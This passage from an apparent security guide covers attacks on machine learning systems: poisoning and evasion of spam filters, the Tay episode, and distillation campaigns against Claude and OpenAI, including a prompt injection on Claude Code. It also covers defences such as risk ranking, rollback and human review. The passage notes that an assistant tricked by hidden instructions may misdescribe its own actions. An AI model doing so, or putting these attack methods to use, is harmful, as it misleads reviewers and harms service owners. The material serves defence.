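| Result | Why it suggests a weak test |
|---|---|
| A larger budget gains nothing | The attacker can still do everything the smaller budget allowed, and more |
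| Unlimited changes do not always succeed | The attacker could replace the whole input |
| Seeing only answers works better than full access | Full access includes the answers |
| Random changes succeed where a directed search fails | The search is probably stuck |
| Doubling the number of search steps raises success | The search stopped too early |
| The attack also fails without the defence | The attack may simply not work |

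Suppose an attack on an image classifier succeeds 8% of the time when it may change each colour value by up to 8 steps, and the success rate is still 8% when the limit is raised to 64 steps. The tester should fix the attack before drawing any conclusion about the classifier. A test with no such signs of a faulty attack may still have missed a better one, and Carlini and colleagues warn against following any checklist blindly.

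It also matters how the tester combines results. Suppose that one attack fools a model on 40 of 100 inputs and another fools it on 40 different ones. Each attack alone leaves an accuracy of 60%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on 80 inputs and leaves 20%. If *f* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the right figure is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\;\min_{a}\; f(a(x))$$

where *a* runs over the attacks and *n* is the number of inputs. The tester should report it together with the accuracy on clean inputs, since a system that rejects everything is also hard to attack.

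Somebody should also check the apparent successes by hand. An attack program may learn to get a high score from an automatic grader without doing anything harmful, so Nasr and colleagues verified all their attacks manually.

Outside testers need working code, or they will spend most of their time rebuilding the defences. The team behind the 2018 study spent five times as long on rebuilding as on evaluation. A report should also state what the tester could not do. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of combined jailbreak defences, identifies the one defence for which an adaptive attack was beyond its budget. It also presents its results as those of a harder test, not as corrections to the original papers.

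### What persistence adds

The spammer with many variants, discussed earlier, needed only one to get through, and the same arithmetic applies to any attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.1%, the attacker needs about 3,000 attempts. In the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, 0.4% of the submissions against MELON succeeded on one of the models. At that rate, about 750 submissions give a 95% chance of at least one success, and many people working on the same challenge can easily submit that many.

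The formula also shows how little a short test can rule out. As in the earlier comparison of a model with its copy, 300 trials with no successes show only that the success rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. By the same reasoning, the output filter's record of 15,000 failed attacks would put the rate below about 0.02%. Random tests reveal even less about very rare faults. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion, but an attacker who searches for the fault may find it much sooner.

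Real attempts are rarely independent, because attackers learn from failure. In the 500-round campaigns, nothing got through for a long time and then almost everything did, so the early success rate was a poor guide to the later one. An average success rate can also overstate how much an attacker gains by persisting. A rate of 1% might mean that the attack works once in a hundred tries on every task, in which case persistence helps, or that it always works on one task in a hundred and never on the others, in which case persistence doesn't help. The tester can distinguish these cases by repeating the attack many times on each task.

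A defender can also limit the number of attempts. If the service closes an account after 20 failed attacks, an attacker with a 1% success rate has an 18% chance of succeeding before that happens. With 15 accounts, the chance is back to 95%. The limit also depends on the service detecting failed attacks.

### Do full-knowledge tests exaggerate?

Few real attackers have a defence's source code, its parameters and a cluster of graphics processors. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power to test whether a defence can be broken at all, rather than what resources that takes. A company might reasonably object that this is the wrong question for a spam filter.

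Their own results give the objection some support. The contestants did not know which defences they faced, and at most 2.4% of their submissions against MELON succeeded on any model. MELON cut the success rate from 11.1% to 0.4% on one model, although the rate rose slightly on another. These figures come from a single task, but they suggest that MELON stops many ordinary attempts.

However, withholding MELON's design from the attacking program did little to protect the defence. The program still succeeded 76% of the time, and knowing the design added only 19 percentage points. Designs also leak or appear in published papers, and a defender can't make them secret again.

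If a system fails against an attacker who has full knowledge of the defence, the defender should test it against weaker attackers, starting with one who is unaware of the defence. If that attack also succeeds, the defence is nearly worthless. Carlini and Wagner use the intermediate case, an attacker who knows the design but not the parameters, only for defences that stop the unaware attacker but not the fully informed one.

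A defence in this middle group may still be worth having. Suppose a service faces 1,000 attacks a month, all of which would succeed without a defence. Of these, 990 copy known methods and 10 adapt. A detector that stops 95% of the copied attacks and none of the adaptive ones cuts the number of successful attacks to about 60. But if each adaptive attack does 100 times as much harm as a copied one, the detector prevents less than half of the total harm. The defender therefore needs to estimate how many real attackers adapt and what they want, which a laboratory test cannot show.

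## Set priorities from attacks on deployed systems

Most of the attacks on training described earlier, including those by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues on SpamBayes, were demonstrations, which show that an attack is possible. To decide what to defend against first, a defender also needs to know whether anyone attempts the attack outside the laboratory, how often it succeeds, and how much harm it does before someone notices. Defenders can learn only part of this from the record of hostile attacks, most of which comes from the companies under attack.

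### Spammers who train the filter

Google has given one of the clearest first-hand accounts of a causative attack on a working service. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) reports that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly mark large amounts of spam as "not spam" to shift Gmail's filter in their favour. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. These are causative integrity attacks, probably indiscriminate, since a spam group wants its mail in general to get through. Huang and colleagues pointed out this weakness in large webmail services in 2011. Bursztein's account is good evidence that spammers try this attack. It gives no evidence that the attack works, because it doesn't say whether any attempt changed what the filter let through. It also doesn't say how many accounts took part.

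Evasion is far more common. One spammer noticed that when an email contained the same attachment several times, Gmail displayed only the last copy. He put the names of reputable websites in the first copy, which the reader would never see, to make the message look more trustworthy to the filter. This is an exploratory attack on integrity, similar to the good-word attacks. Attackers can also use underground services instead of finding such tricks themselves. Bursztein describes some that test a malicious file against all antivirus products, and others that disguise the file and offer a warranty. Attackers can also buy accounts and internet addresses, in markets that he attributes largely to the limits that services place on each account.

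Some of Bursztein's cases are harder to classify. In 2017 a group from the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push down the CNN app in two app stores. He counts this as data poisoning, but it is a causative attack only if a model trains on the ratings. If a store just averages them, there is no learner to attack, and the campaign is ordinary abuse. In both cases, his advice is to check whether feedback is authentic and combine it with other signals before penalising anyone.

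### Was Tay poisoned?

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter and other services, in March 2016. Within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down. Fortune (2016) describes a causative attack in which pranksters, many from 4chan and 8chan, held offensive conversations with Tay, which learned from them and produced abuse. CNN (2016) attributes some of the posts to a simpler trick. Anyone could tell Tay "repeat after me" and it would post whatever they said, which would have worked even on a chatbot that didn't learn from its conversations.

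PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, which reproduces a case study from MITRE ATLAS, classifies the whole episode as poisoning. The label matters because the two faults need different repairs. Removing the repeat command would have stopped the repeated messages but left whatever Tay had learned, while turning off learning would have left the repeat command working. Microsoft admitted a "critical oversight" but did not explain it. An investigator with the conversation logs could take a copy of Tay from launch day and replay the last few exchanges before each abusive post. If the copy produced the same post, that post did not depend on what Tay had learned from the public. Without such a test, the Tay case is weaker evidence of poisoning than its catalogue title suggests.

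### Copying language models at scale

The largest recorded attacks on language models are extraction campaigns. Developers usually call them *distillation attacks*, because the attacker trains a model on a better model's answers. They are exploratory and violate privacy in the broad sense, since the secret is the model's capabilities. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning instead of a summary. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying its model Claude through fraudulent accounts. MiniMax alone accounted for over 13 million exchanges. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *KI-Firma Anthropic* reports much larger figures from Anthropic seven months later.

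The attackers in OpenAI's case used a cleverer method. OpenAI's service sends the model's hidden reasoning to the customer's software in encrypted form, and the software returns it with the next request. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, the attackers took encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked a model in another to decrypt it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says that nobody broke the encryption. Independent researchers successfully tested a similar attack on three developers' systems in early July 2026, the same month as the campaign. The time between a laboratory attack and a hostile one can therefore be very short.

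The number of requests per account shows why limits on single accounts do so little against these campaigns.

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Requests per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies against Claude, disclosed February 2026 | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| Against Claude, May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 | About 43,000 |
| Moonshot against Claude, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 |
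| Against OpenAI's models, 24 and 25 July 2026 | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | About 4 |

In the last two campaigns, each account sent an average of two to six requests a day, so a limit of 100 a day would have changed nothing. The accounts in the second row averaged about 470 a day. With a limit of 100, the attackers would have needed about 16,400 accounts to send as many requests, and Anthropic reports a single proxy network that ran more than 20,000 at once. A defender has to look for links between accounts instead. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times.

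These attackers also seem willing to change targets. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had cut the data harvested by 90% to 99%. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports claims from anonymous sources that the attackers then turned to OpenAI. If so, the defences protected Anthropic but reduced total copying by much less. Anthropic can also measure only the harvesting it recognises, so its figures would improve if distillers learned to resemble ordinary customers.

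Three developers describe similar methods, so large-scale extraction is probably real. Who was responsible and how much they gained are much less certain. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for its claim about Moonshot, which had denied in July that it built its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from industry partners, but outsiders can't check this. Anthropic also uses the case to argue for export controls on chips, so it has a political interest in the conclusion.

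A joint advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), names six companies, but it contains at least one error. It says that DeepSeek extracted data from GPT-5 and other models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

According to the advisory, MiniMax also used a hostile prompt injection to try to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into believing that it was a MiniMax product. This is direct injection, and the advisory covers it in one sentence, without giving the wording or the result. A company can't use it to estimate how often strangers hide instructions in the documents its assistant reads. The backdoored language models described earlier don't help estimate the frequency of attacks either, because researchers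 made them all.

### What the record leaves out

Evasion leaves plenty of evidence because users see the spam in their inboxes and complain, but successful poisoning may look like an ordinary mistake by the model. In the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, the filter caught more spam than before, and the victim of a focused attack may never learn that an email was missing.

A small calculation shows how much this distorts the record. Suppose that defenders notice 90% of successful evasions but only 5% of successful poisonings. If they record 900 evasions and one poisoning, the best estimate of the true numbers is 1,000 and 20, a ratio of 50 to 1 instead of 900 to 1. An empty record is also weak evidence. With 58 successful poisonings, there would still be about a 5% chance that nobody had noticed any of them. (The detection rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

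Publication also biases the record toward unusual cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that it covers the most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. Some model copying also leaves very little evidence for the developer to find. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign buyers purchase logs of other people's conversations with the models, conducted through legitimate accounts. The buyers never query the model themselves, so query limits don't apply to them.

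Surveys of practitioners could fill some of these gaps, but many practitioners know little about the attacks. Appel cites an interview study by Boenisch and colleagues in which almost two-thirds of the practitioners rated security as important or very important, yet 24% had not heard of any of the common attacks the interviewers mentioned, and people are unlikely to report an attack they have never heard of. Appel's review also found that most research on attacks concerns evasion, while practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft. The extraction campaigns and the false reports to Gmail suggest that those worries are reasonable.

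Researchers also tend to study a model alone, whereas an attacker can target the easiest part of the whole system. Apruzzese and colleagues, whose work Appel summarises, argue that economics is the main driver of security, so research that ignores it may produce unrealistic solutions. A defence should raise the attacker's costs as much as possible while costing the defender as little as possible. The Gmail attachment trick supports this view, because it required no calculation and relied on how Gmail displayed a message. But simple tricks are easier to recognise afterwards, so attackers may use sophisticated methods more often than the record suggests.

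### Ranking the classes for one system

A defender can rank attacks by the loss to expect from each in a year:

$$R = n\,s\,h\,t$$

Here *n* is the number of attempts a year, *s* the share that succeed, *h* the loss per day while an attack is working, and *t* the number of days until the defender notices and repairs the damage. If the defender has a constant chance *q* of noticing each day, *t* averages 1/*q*. The attacker's cost affects *n*, because few people will attempt an attack that costs more than it earns.

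The table applies this to two systems. One is the mail service from the earlier cost example, where a missed spam costs 1 and a blocked legitimate message costs 100. The other is a company assistant that reads email and documents from outside the company. The dictionary attack blocks 12% of legitimate mail, as in the SpamBayes experiment. The other figures are invented, and a defender would replace them with estimates for their own system.

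| Attack | What the attacker needs | Attempts a year | Success | Loss per day | Days | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mail filter** | | | | | | |
| Disguised spam (exploratory, integrity) | Trial messages | 200 | 50% | 1,000 | 2 | 200,000 |
| Focused attack (causative, availability) | Knowledge of an expected email | 0.2 | 80% | 2,000 | 100 | 32,000 |
| False "not spam" reports (causative, integrity) | Many accounts | 4 | 25% | 3,000 | 10 | 30,000 |
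| Dictionary attack (causative, availability) | 1% of training mail | 0.2 | 50% | 120,000 | 2 | 24,000 |
| **Assistant** | | | | | | |
| False document in its collection (integrity) | A way to add a document | 5 | 50% | 1,000 | 50 | 125,000 |
| Instructions hidden in an email (exploratory, privacy) | One email | 100 | 2% | 10,000 | 2 | 40,000 |
| Backdoor in the supplied model (causative, integrity) | Access to the supplier's training | 0.01 | 50% | 10,000 | 200 | 10,000 |

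For the mail filter, evasion comes first because it is frequent, although a single successful dictionary attack does 120 times as much harm as a single successful evasion. For the assistant, the false document comes first because it stays in the collection for weeks. Extraction isn't in the table. A company that rents its model loses little when somebody copies it, but extraction might well top the list for the model's developer. The published record comes largely from developers, so another company shouldn't simply adopt their priorities.

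The figure for focused attacks is the least reliable because victims rarely notice them. At 1.25 attempts a year instead of 0.2, these attacks would cost as much as disguised spam, and a defender who has never seen one can't tell which rate is more accurate. It is therefore worth calculating the table twice, once with the best estimate of each *n* and once with the highest value that the record doesn't rule out. If a class ranks near the top only in the second version, there is good reason to improve monitoring before buying an expensive defence.

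The formula also helps to compare measures. Noticing disguised spam after one day instead of two would save the mail service 100,000 a year. Preventing every dictionary attack and half of the successful false-report campaigns would save 39,000. The second option could still be better value if it costs a tenth as much. That is plausible if it requires only a cap on reports per user and a test of each retrained filter before it goes live.

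### Limiting damage when a defence fails

A defender can also reduce *h* and *t* without knowing which attack will succeed. The most direct way is to limit what the system can do when it gives a wrong answer. A mail service can move suspected spam to a folder instead of deleting it, so that a blocked order is delayed rather than lost. The owner of an assistant can let it draft messages to anyone but send them only to addresses the owner has used before. If that rule cut the daily loss from hidden instructions from 10,000 to 500, the yearly loss in the table would fall from 40,000 to 2,000, even if the model followed hidden instructions just as often. The owner would have to approve each new address, which would be a nuisance for a sales team but hardly noticeable for most other people.

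Human review suits actions that are rare and could do serious harm. If an assistant takes 10,000 actions a day and 1% of them need approval, reviewing them at two minutes each takes over three hours. At 10%, the work would take more than four people working full time, and they would probably start to approve requests without reading them. Reviewers should see the actual recipient, amount or attachment, because an assistant deceived by hidden instructions may describe its action misleadingly.

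Monitoring effects instead of inputs can catch attacks that nobody predicted. When the price of bitcoin soared in 2017, criminals began to mine it on Google's cloud computers. They got in through free trials, stolen credit cards and hijacked accounts, but mining changed each machine's resource use in much the same way. Bursztein reports that a system already monitoring for such changes let Google curb the abuse. Similarly, a sudden rise in an assistant's messages to new addresses could reveal an attack, whether the cause was an injected email or a backdoor.

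### Checking and restoring models

Bursztein recommends that a retrained model go live only if it correctly classifies a "golden dataset", a curated set of known attacks and normal content. Unlike RONI, this check tests the model after training on all the new data, so it can also catch a dictionary attack split among many messages.

The set must be large enough for the damage to show. With 1,000 legitimate messages, a rise in false positives from 0.1% to 12% means about 120 errors instead of one. A rise to 0.3% means only three errors, which could easily be chance. With 10,000 messages, the same rise would mean 30 errors instead of ten. The set also has to come from sources that the attacker can't influence. Like RONI, the test will usually miss focused attacks and backdoors.

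He also suggests running the new model alongside the old one on the same traffic, without acting on the new model's answers, so that people can inspect a sample of the messages on which the two disagree. This covers mail that the curated set lacks, but a patient attacker can avoid notice by keeping each change small. If each weekly model misses 1% more spam than the one before, no single comparison looks alarming, but after a year the filter misses 68% more. The defender should therefore also compare the new model with one from several months ago.

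When a bad model goes live, the quickest repair is often to restore an earlier one, so the defender has to keep copies for longer than an attack is likely to go unnoticed. For the focused attack in the table, that means at least 100 days, or 15 weekly models. If a test can detect the fault, and the fault persists once it has appeared, a binary search will find the first bad model among 52 weekly copies in at most six tests. The defender can then look for the attacker's examples in that model's training data, and must remove them before retraining or the fault will come back.

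Restoring an old model does little against evasion, since the old model may accept the same disguised messages and wasn't trained on recent spam. Slowing or stopping automatic processing while someone works on a fix is more useful. Bursztein recommends preparing to do this, and knowing whom to call, before an incident. For an assistant, the defender also needs dated copies of its memory and document collection, since restoring the weights doesn't remove anything planted there.
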